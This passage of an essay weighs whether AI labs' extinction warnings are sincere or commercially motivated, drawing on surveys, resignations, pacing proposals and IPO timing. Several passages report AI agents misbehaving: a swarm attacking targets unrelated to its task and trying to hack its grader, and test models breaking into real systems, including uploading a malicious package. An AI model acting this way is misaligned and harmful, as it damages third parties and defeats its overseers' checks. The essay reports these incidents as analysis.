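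Another test is whether people with less to gain share the concern. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical answer in a 2022 survey was 5%. Researchers could all be wrong, but a desire to sell shares cannot explain why academics agree with Amodei.

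Motives matter most for claims that outsiders cannot check. A lab knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't, so a legislator who hears from the lab that one of them is dangerous has to decide how much to believe it. Giving independent testers access to the model would reduce the need to guess at the lab's motives.

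## What developers say when their incentives differ

If labs warn of danger only because it is profitable, their people should sound calmer when a warning would earn them nothing or cost them money. Developers have discussed AI's risks as students, in meetings with colleagues, when resigning and in the months before a share sale. They had some reason to slant what they said in each setting, but the reason was not always the same, so a fear expressed in all of them is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

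### Before there was a company to promote

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a debate about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on making future AI safe. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements once all five participants were happy with it. The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is edited and partly paraphrased, so it is a better guide to what people argued than to their exact words.

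Alexander cites the debate as evidence that lab leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This overstates what Amodei said. He treated world-ending AI as a real possibility, but he spent much of the meeting arguing that Yudkowsky's fears were exaggerated. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, covers the world with smiley faces. Amodei thought only a very strangely written AI would do this. He suggested that many dangerous AIs would fail because of some mistaken belief about the world before they became a threat. Yudkowsky answered that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

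By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 55 staff, funded by donations. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. But he called this a "tail risk" and disagreed with people who thought it the likely outcome. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that how to make AI safe would become clear as AGI approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He also said he was not trying to slow AI down.

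Amodei was far more alarmed when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. He may have changed his mind because the models had become much more capable, or he may have found that alarm suited the company he now runs. His early statements can't settle which, but they rule out the crudest commercial explanation, that he made up the danger once he had something to sell. An ambitious young man might enjoy talking about the fate of humanity, but in 2013 Amodei was defending the duller view, which makes it harder to put his early interest down to self-importance.

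The 2017 interview is also evidence about whether Amodei wanted upheaval. He thought AGI might eventually end disease and war and let people become whoever they wanted to be. He expected the meaning of money to change so much that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI". Yet the political turmoil of the previous year troubled him, partly because AGI might arrive during it. He wanted people to develop AGI "in a stable political environment", under intelligent leaders with reasonable views. Someone who saw upheaval as the way to a new society would have welcomed the turmoil.

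Even so, he had reason to sound responsible, because he used the podcast, which gives career advice, to invite applications to OpenAI. He was also speaking only for himself, nine years before the warnings of 2026.

Sam Altman's early remarks are more alarming than Amodei's but less disinterested. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post from before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than out of malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. He also considered an idea that attracts successionists, that evolution might move on to a fitter species. He wrote that this would in some sense be the system working as designed, but that as a human being he felt "we should fight it".

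In June of that year Altman told a conference that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) repeats the remark from Business Insider. Altman added that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety. The line about great companies sounds damning, though he was probably joking. Taken literally, it doesn't fit the upheaval reading, in which the good things follow from the catastrophe, because Altman said they would come before it.

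But Altman was then the head of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he had just put money into a company that did AI safety research. Later that year he helped found OpenAI. His fear may have been real, but expressing it was also useful to someone about to raise money for a laboratory that promised safe AI. Amodei's record is better evidence of sincerity because, as a biophysicist, he had little to gain.

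### Private conversations

A lab leader can hide a plan from the public more easily than from the colleagues who would have to carry it out. Alexander quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI that describes a dispute there in 2017. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not understand how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

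Here the sincere and commercial motives belong to different people in the same company, and neither Amodei nor Brockman was hoping for disorder. In private, with no customers or voters listening, Amodei's side was looking for a way to prevent a race. His private conduct matched his public statements. That July he told Wiblin that he hoped the labs would cooperate and that friendships between their leaders made conflict less likely. According to Hedley, Brockman thought like a businessman.

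But Hedley was recalling the dispute about nine years later, and Amodei had done the hiring. Brockman's question is also less revealing than it sounds, because anyone who wants to build advanced AI has to ask where the money will come from, however frightened they are, and a person who thinks only their own lab can be trusted will want that lab to win.

The same investigation drew on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman. The writers included Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Both later left and founded their own AI companies. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine's reporters described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". If the allegations are true, listeners should give less weight to whatever Altman says about the danger of AI,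 because a man who deceives his colleagues could be overstating the danger or understating it.

In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose mild words for the press to sound sensible, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

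The commercial reading predicts the opposite, because executives whose warnings were only a pitch should sound more relaxed in private. Coxon's account also agrees with Samuel Marks's remark that senior people are more worried. Axios adds that its reporters spoke with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But executives can have a motive to sound worried at work too, such as keeping a nervous safety researcher from resigning.

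Nobody in these accounts describes unemployment, accidents or any other harm as useful. The testimony that best supports the view that developers want upheaval comes from David Krueger, in parliamentary evidence published by openparliament.ca. He said some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI", which they regard as the natural next step in evolution. He was referring to public comments, but named nobody in that answer. He also put this motive last, after the belief that somebody else will build AI anyway and the desire to make a lot of money.

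Nobody in these recollections talks about harm being useful. That is only weak evidence against the view that developers want upheaval, because the recollections are few, most come from people who had fallen out with the company they describe, and journalists chose which ones to print. The emails, notes and diaries that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are separate evidence.

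### Resigning, and agreeing with someone who has

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. He left while Anthropic was reportedly planning to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). How much he lost depends on how many shares he already owned outright.

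Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company wanted him to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Alexander reports that he refused even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. What he expected when he refused matters more than whether he eventually lost the money. He later founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

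Fame is an unlikely motive for Coxon's resignation, though critics could suggest it, because earlier dramatic resignations drew much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of them. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw it in the first two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, but he could not have counted on that. Judging by Sharma's experience, he would have been giving up a fortune for a week or so of modest attention.

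Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Opposition to data centres had grown since February, so Coxon's readers were more inclined to think badly of the industry. Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Coxon is therefore not more credible than Sharma because of a hundred million views.

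Some people give up very little when they leave an AI developer. Amodei and Sutskever started companies after leaving OpenAI, and a founder's stake in a successful AI company can be worth far more than the job he left. Their exits may have been just as sincere as Coxon's, but nobody can tell that from what they gave up.

What Coxon said about his former employers is at least as informative as what he gave up. He accused them of "gambling with our lives", so he had no reason to flatter them. He reported no fraud or secret wish for chaos, though evidence of either would have made his case much stronger. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no rival will behave as responsibly as they will. So even a critic of the company described its people as sincere about the danger. He was harsher about OpenAI,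 where he said staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right about both companies, their warnings need different explanations, and a commercial motive is more plausible for OpenAI's.

Three researchers still at Anthropic then supported him. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger and Marks published the statements that alarmed Cal Newport. Marks made clear that he was speaking for himself. According to Nolan, Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee repeating a company line would not name profit as a motive.

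They probably gave up much less by speaking than Coxon did by resigning. They kept their jobs, and a company that presents itself as the most safety-conscious lab can tolerate frank employees and may even benefit from them. Hubinger also softened his statement by writing that Anthropic was "trying its best". Because the researchers work together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

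People who resign are likely to be among the most frightened at a lab. Coxon's colleagues lead research teams, not the company. An executive with purely commercial aims could employ all of them and publish their fears because doing so was good for business.

### A letter the employers endorsed

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison noted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Clark, Sutskever, Amodei and Pachocki.

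The letter is cautiously worded. It says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", though this is not guaranteed, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. It also says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

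They were asking for a way to slow AI development without asking anyone to use it. Fortune (2026) calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The request does not specify how fast is too fast or who would decide.

A signature on such a letter would be good evidence of fear if it had angered the signatory's boss, but many of the bosses supported the letter. Mowshowitz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. He thought that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest". Signing may therefore have taken little courage for an OpenAI employee. The signatures of Google and Meta staff would be stronger evidence if their employers disapproved.

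A purely commercial lab could also support the request. A limit on the whole industry would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, because none of its rivals could overtake it. Official restrictions had also begun to affect individual companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A frightened researcher and an executive who wanted more predictable rules could both sign the letter, which makes it a good example of pooling.

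The letter fits less well with the idea that developers want upheaval. People who wanted AI to overturn society would have little reason to help governments slow it down, unless they were confident that nobody would ever build the means to do so. The letter is useful as evidence mainly because it shows how widely the labs' staff were willing to express concern in public. Even that evidence is limited, since 1,324 people are a small share of the workforce at companies as large as Google and Meta.

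### Researchers outside the labs

In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and most had no AI company to promote. The question, as Alexander quotes it, covered extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He also reports that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

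The wording covers more than extinction. A respondent who expected machines to make all the important decisions while people lived on comfortably could reasonably count that as severe disempowerment. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Nolan reports that in the earlier 2022 survey, the typical estimate rose from 5% to 10% when respondents were asked specifically about people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Researchers evidently don't have a settled figure in mind, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

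Another objection is that many of the people invited to take part in surveys like this one never reply. If worried researchers were keener to answer, the results would make the whole field look more worried than it is. The possible size of the error is easy to work out. Let *r* be the share of invited researchers who replied and *s* the share of those replies that put the risk at 10% or more. The share of all invited researchers who hold that view must then lie between

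*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

The lower limit is the share if nobody who ignored the survey was that worried, and the upper limit is the share if all of them were. In a hypothetical survey where one in five people replied and half of those gave 10% or more, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

That range is much too wide to support the claim that most AI researchers are seriously worried. But even the lowest figure, which assumes that nobody who didn't reply sees a substantial risk, means that one researcher in ten does. That is enough to show that the fear exists well beyond the companies that might profit from it.

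Academics have some stake too. They compete for grants, some hope for jobs at the labs, and a field that might end the world attracts more money and attention. They also hear the labs' warnings, so their agreement is not fully independent. But the typical answer in the 2022 survey was already 5%, and lab leaders did not sign the extinction statement until May 2023, so the statement cannot explain that figure. The higher figures from 2024 could reflect better models or more publicity.

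Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the one with the most to sell says he isn't worried. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google and now campaigns about the danger, as does Yoshua Bengio, who was not working for a major AI company. This pattern would be odd if the fear came from commerce, but three people prove nothing about an industry, and LeCun could be right.

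Some informed people outside the AI companies fear catastrophe without being paid to, which makes it more plausible that developers' warnings are sincere. Their fear does not show that Altman or Amodei feels the same. A lab leader could fake it, and would probably be more convincing if many respected scientists really felt it.

### Job forecasts before a share sale

The host of the Big Technology podcast began a July 2025 interview with Amodei by reminding him of his forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs (Singju Post, 2025). Amodei was still making that forecast in January 2026.

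By June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, he and Altman had apparently changed their position. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, wrote that both men had "withdrawn" their predictions of a jobs apocalypse. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, made the weaker claim that they had "begun to walk back" their claims.

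Those are different accusations, and Ma doesn't quote either man retracting anything. Amodei originally said only that AI *could* displace half of these jobs within one to five years. He might since have lowered the number, moved the date or talked more about the new jobs that could appear. The last would be a change of emphasis, which someone who still believed the forecast could make honestly. Sacks is also a poor witness on this point, because he had been accusing the labs of fear-mongering for some time and wanted to show that they had damaged public trust.

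This uncertainty weakens the evidence. With the probabilities invented earlier for softened forecasts, 0.6 for a commercially motivated lab and 0.3 for a sincere one, seeing the softening for oneself would favour the commercial reading by two to one. But suppose that journalists would report a softening 90% of the time when one had happened, and 30% of the time when a lab had merely changed its emphasis or said nothing new. The probability of reading such a report is

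(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.66

if the lab is commercially motivated, and

(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.48

if it is sincere. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, which is not much to build a case on.

If the two men did soften their forecasts, commercial interest is still the best explanation. Sacks was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half-ownership of AI companies, and he thought the frightening forecasts had made the idea popular. A company about to sell shares would want to calm public anger. An honest forecaster would also revise his views when mass layoffs failed to appear, but that doesn't explain why both men would do so just before their companies planned to go public.

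A softer tone could also fit the view that developers want upheaval, since a lab that wanted mass unemployment might prefer governments not to prepare for it. But such a lab would have had the same reason to keep quiet in 2025, when Amodei was making the forecast as loudly as he could.

Warnings of extinction, by contrast, grew louder between June and September, as Anthropic's planned listing came closer. The September warnings went beyond how powerful the models were. Hubinger said publicly that his company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. His statement makes the cynical commercial explanation less convincing, in which job losses frighten voters while a machine that might kill everyone impresses investors.

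### What a prospectus can show

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, known as an S-1, describing their business and the risks to it. Investors can sue if it contains serious falsehoods or omits something important. Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks in an S-1, perhaps including existential ones. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, so the filing did not add to its public statements at the time.

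The legal penalties make a prospectus more trustworthy than an essay or a podcast. But a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk and seldom does for including one that never materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. A sentence admitting that advanced AI might cause human extinction would therefore reveal little about what the executives believe, because the lawyers might have included it as a routine precaution, like a warning about earthquakes.

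The law also does least to deter misleading statements about extinction, because no shareholders would be left to sue if it happened. It is a stronger deterrent against misleading statements about the next few years, such as what the company expects to earn and from whom. A lab might tell voters not to worry about their jobs, but tell investors that it expects to earn a large part of what employers now pay in wages. It would then have given two accounts of the same forecast, and investors could hold it in court only to the one it gave them.

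Specific commitments would be stronger evidence that a developer is afraid. A company might tell investors that it will hold back a profitable model that it cannot make safe, and that they should expect to lose money as a result. Investors would presumably pay less for its shares, so a purely commercial lab would want to omit such a promise or make it too vague to matter.

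## What companies do with their models

A lab that fears its own models can hold one back, delay training the next, or let inspectors in, and each of these requires a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs publicly agreed that AI was moving too fast. Their companies' actions before and after that show how much they were willing to give up.

### The September proposal

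Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

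He proposed three steps. First, each leading lab would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

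Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't slow anything. The second step depended on rival companies and the third on foreign governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. He promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", terms that a purely commercial lab could also have offered.

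In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead by 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

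Support from the leader's rivals suggests that the proposal does more than protect the leader. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had both endorsed the essay by evening. Altman promised to admit evaluators too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In Anthropic's version, evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. That right could hurt the company, because it cannot choose what they publish.

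A commercial explanation covers the rivals as well. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch. If all the labs cut spending at once, each could save money without falling behind the others.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale can cost a company a lot of money, so the decision looks like evidence of sincere concern about safety. But AI shares were falling that month and Anthropic was doing better than OpenAI, so it may have been a poor time to sell anyway.

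### The waiver and the lawsuit

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rival labs talk about safety. Officials would only have to permit these talks, not take part in them.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". Altman gave this suspicion some support when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). A lab can test a model for longer, or train the next one more slowly, without asking a rival's permission. It would need the waiver only for joint limits, which could also save all the companies money.

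Within days, four customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They claimed that the companies had already agreed to slow down, harming paying customers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that he would not wait for one.

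So the subscribers believed the agreement was real, while other critics considered it a show. Their lawsuit also means that calling for a slowdown carried some legal risk. But that risk shows sincerity only if the speaker expected it. Amodei knew about it, since he asked for protection from it. It is harder to say whether Musk considered it before typing his three words.

### Whether anything slowed

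Critics had noticed a gap between AI companies' words and conduct well before September. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes two weeks in June when both companies published warnings and filed to go public. Anthropic also released its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, and raised the weekly usage limits on its coding tool. According to the article, calling for international coordination "costs nothing", and the releases and share sales are the real commitments.

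By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked as the two best models available. Two days later Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

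Releases are a poor measure of pace, though. Models take months to develop, and labs had probably begun work on the November ones before Amodei wrote his essay. He had also said that progress would still seem fast. In August, a month before the essay, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed a lull in releases and wondered whether the race was under a caution flag. Release counts would therefore have shown a slowdown before the September promises but not after them.

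Leicht (2026) says of pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means". He thinks pacing is easy to favour in general, but that any particular way of doing it is much harder to defend. Until the labs choose a particular way, nobody can show that they have broken a promise to pace.

The labs' usual defence is that no company can slow down alone. This explains why a lab might refuse to stop, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse short delays that would barely set the lab back. David Sacks made the same point in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

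In a June post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had proposed a way for the leading lab to act first. The lab with the best model would promise not to use it for research on frontier AI, but would let everyone else use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was, and power would be more evenly spread. He did not want a slowdown himself. He complained that Anthropic claimed to want one but did the opposite, using its best model for its own research and obstructing others who tried to do the same. His plan has a gap, because rivals using the best model might soon build a better one, and the promise would then have to bind them too. But it shows that a worried leading lab had options besides stopping or racing.

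On 30 November Anthropic announced a much weaker version of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested that the law should make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait in the meantime. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to projects including alignment.

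Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the benefit for safety. In his model, the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the rest of the research would go on, though he thought this figure slightly too low. He estimated that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was rapidly improving itself, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

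Both men could be right, since a delay can halve a company's lead and still make the world very little safer. Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by how much it gave up, which is uncertain. Better security also keeps its secrets from competitors, and outsiders have only Amodei's word that training would otherwise have started in November. He announced the delay eleven days after the shares began trading, so the news could not have lowered the price at which Anthropic sold them, unless the prospectus had already disclosed it. Still, Anthropic slowed one training run without waiting for the government, and by Sacks's test that should count a little against his suspicion.

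### Models that labs held back

Anthropic had given up something similar before, when it had much less to lose. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already on sale had narrowed.

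Anthropic's delay is fairly good evidence of sincerity because it brought so little publicity. Few people outside the field had heard of the company in 2022, and it did not advertise its model as too dangerous to sell. But nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would become, so the founders may have meant to give up much less money than they did.

Claude Mythos Preview received enormous publicity when Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix the security holes in their software first. Two months later it released Fable 5 to everyone, describing it as a "Mythos-class" model. The Next Web reports that a safeguard in Fable 5 passes sensitive requests about hacking to an older, weaker model, and that Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

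A lab that wanted disorder could have sold the tool to anyone in April, before banks and software companies had fixed their systems. Anthropic's decision not to is strong evidence against the upheaval reading, at least for cyberattacks. It helps much less in telling the other two readings apart. A frightened company would have wanted the two months to build safeguards, but so would a company afraid of lawsuits and angry customers, which would also have benefited from the attention.

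The government imposed some restrictions, so those are not evidence of a lab's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic suspended two models under export controls after the Commerce Department ordered it in June to cut off all foreign nationals. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them.

### Releasing in steps so that society can adapt

OpenAI's stated policy is to release its models in steps. It published a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019 and the full version that November. Altman argued in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules. He and Pachocki still held this view in June 2026, when they proposed an international body that could slow frontier development so that "societal resilience,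 safety, and alignment can keep pace".

On the surface this resembles the upheaval reading, because OpenAI deliberately exposes society to a disruptive technology, knows that some people will suffer for it, and hopes society will change as a result. A critic could fairly say that the company is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

Releasing models in steps is meant to keep each shock small enough for people to absorb, whereas someone who wants upheaval needs a shock they can't absorb, because the old order has to break. If schools could learn to cope with chatbots by reading about them, without any pupil cheating, the policy of releasing in steps would have worked perfectly, but an advocate of upheaval would consider that outcome a failure.

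A company that believed people change their habits or laws only after something has gone wrong might be tempted to permit a small accident to help bring about those changes. This is close to the philosophers' argument for exploiting accidents. But OpenAI's argument relies on people gaining experience of the technology, which they can do without disaster, and its purpose is to make a later catastrophe less likely.

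The policy could also be an excuse, since a company would release each model soon after it was ready anyway to make money. A lab that meant what it said would choose the size of each step and the time between steps based on how well society was coping, and it would sometimes wait even if it lost sales. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than seven months later, which is too little time for most schools or parliaments to adapt.

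### "Moderate accelerationists"

Some people in the AI safety community think Anthropic's founders were never cautious. They describe the founders as "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly chose the faster course and gave safety as the reason.

Their main evidence dates from before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes how he argued in 2019 that the company should make its language model larger as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He argued that getting ahead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before others caught up. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot.

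The plan worked technically, but the lead did not last. In January 2020 Amodei and several future co-founders of Anthropic published their finding that language models improve predictably as they are made larger and trained with more data and computing power, so competitors could see where to spend their money. OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 that June. Researchers at Google and Meta then pressed their employers for the resources to build something similar, but the large investments came only after ChatGPT.

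The critics conclude that "somebody will build it anyway" was untrue when Amodei's circle first acted on it, and that the circle helped to make it true. They guess that something like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed. No one can check that guess, and Google had invented the underlying technique and had plenty of computers. The founders' defenders reply that leaving the work to people who did not worry about the danger would have been worse. Amodei also wanted larger models for his research. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed one strong enough to discuss human values with the people training it.

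"Accelerationist" is a fair word for this if it means that they deliberately went fast to get their lead. It would be unfair to suggest that they wanted the harms, which the lead was supposed to prevent. The same lead in a slower industry would have given them even more time for safety work, and Hao reports nothing to suggest that Amodei would have turned it down.

In Part 2, Amodei explains Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes rivals copy its good practices. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in it. He says this works better for the leading company, but he now concedes part of the criticism, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies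 that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low. Amodei also admits that a company in second place can still influence others' practices, though less strongly, which weakens the case for being first.

### Promises kept, weakened and dropped

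In September, Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and by the end of November Amodei had reported that they had started work.

Anthropic has weakened the promise it made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the web page *What's Happening Now*, a newer policy commits the company to being open and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it "significantly less constrained than before". Matching rivals is an odd standard for a company that thinks they are careless. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. No outsider could show that Anthropic had broken that promise, because it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

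OpenAI has dropped at least one commitment. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

*What's Happening Now* also reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the government put the company on a national security blacklist. A company thinking only of the next contract would probably have agreed. But the refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders object to certain uses by governments, and a person can object to those uses without fearing a loss of control of AI.

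In June Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Leicht complained in November that nobody knew how to coordinate a slowdown, which suggests that any such meetings had settled little.

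The labs have been most reliable when they knew in advance what a promise would require, such as desks for evaluators or a six-week delay. They have backed away from promises that might have required them to stop while competitors carried on. A company pursuing profit would behave this way, but so would one that feared catastrophe and thought a careful lab had to stay in the lead.

### Break-ins during tests

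Labs test their models' hacking ability on practice targets. In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real systems instead. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic said its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. It also blamed the models for dismissing signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems too.

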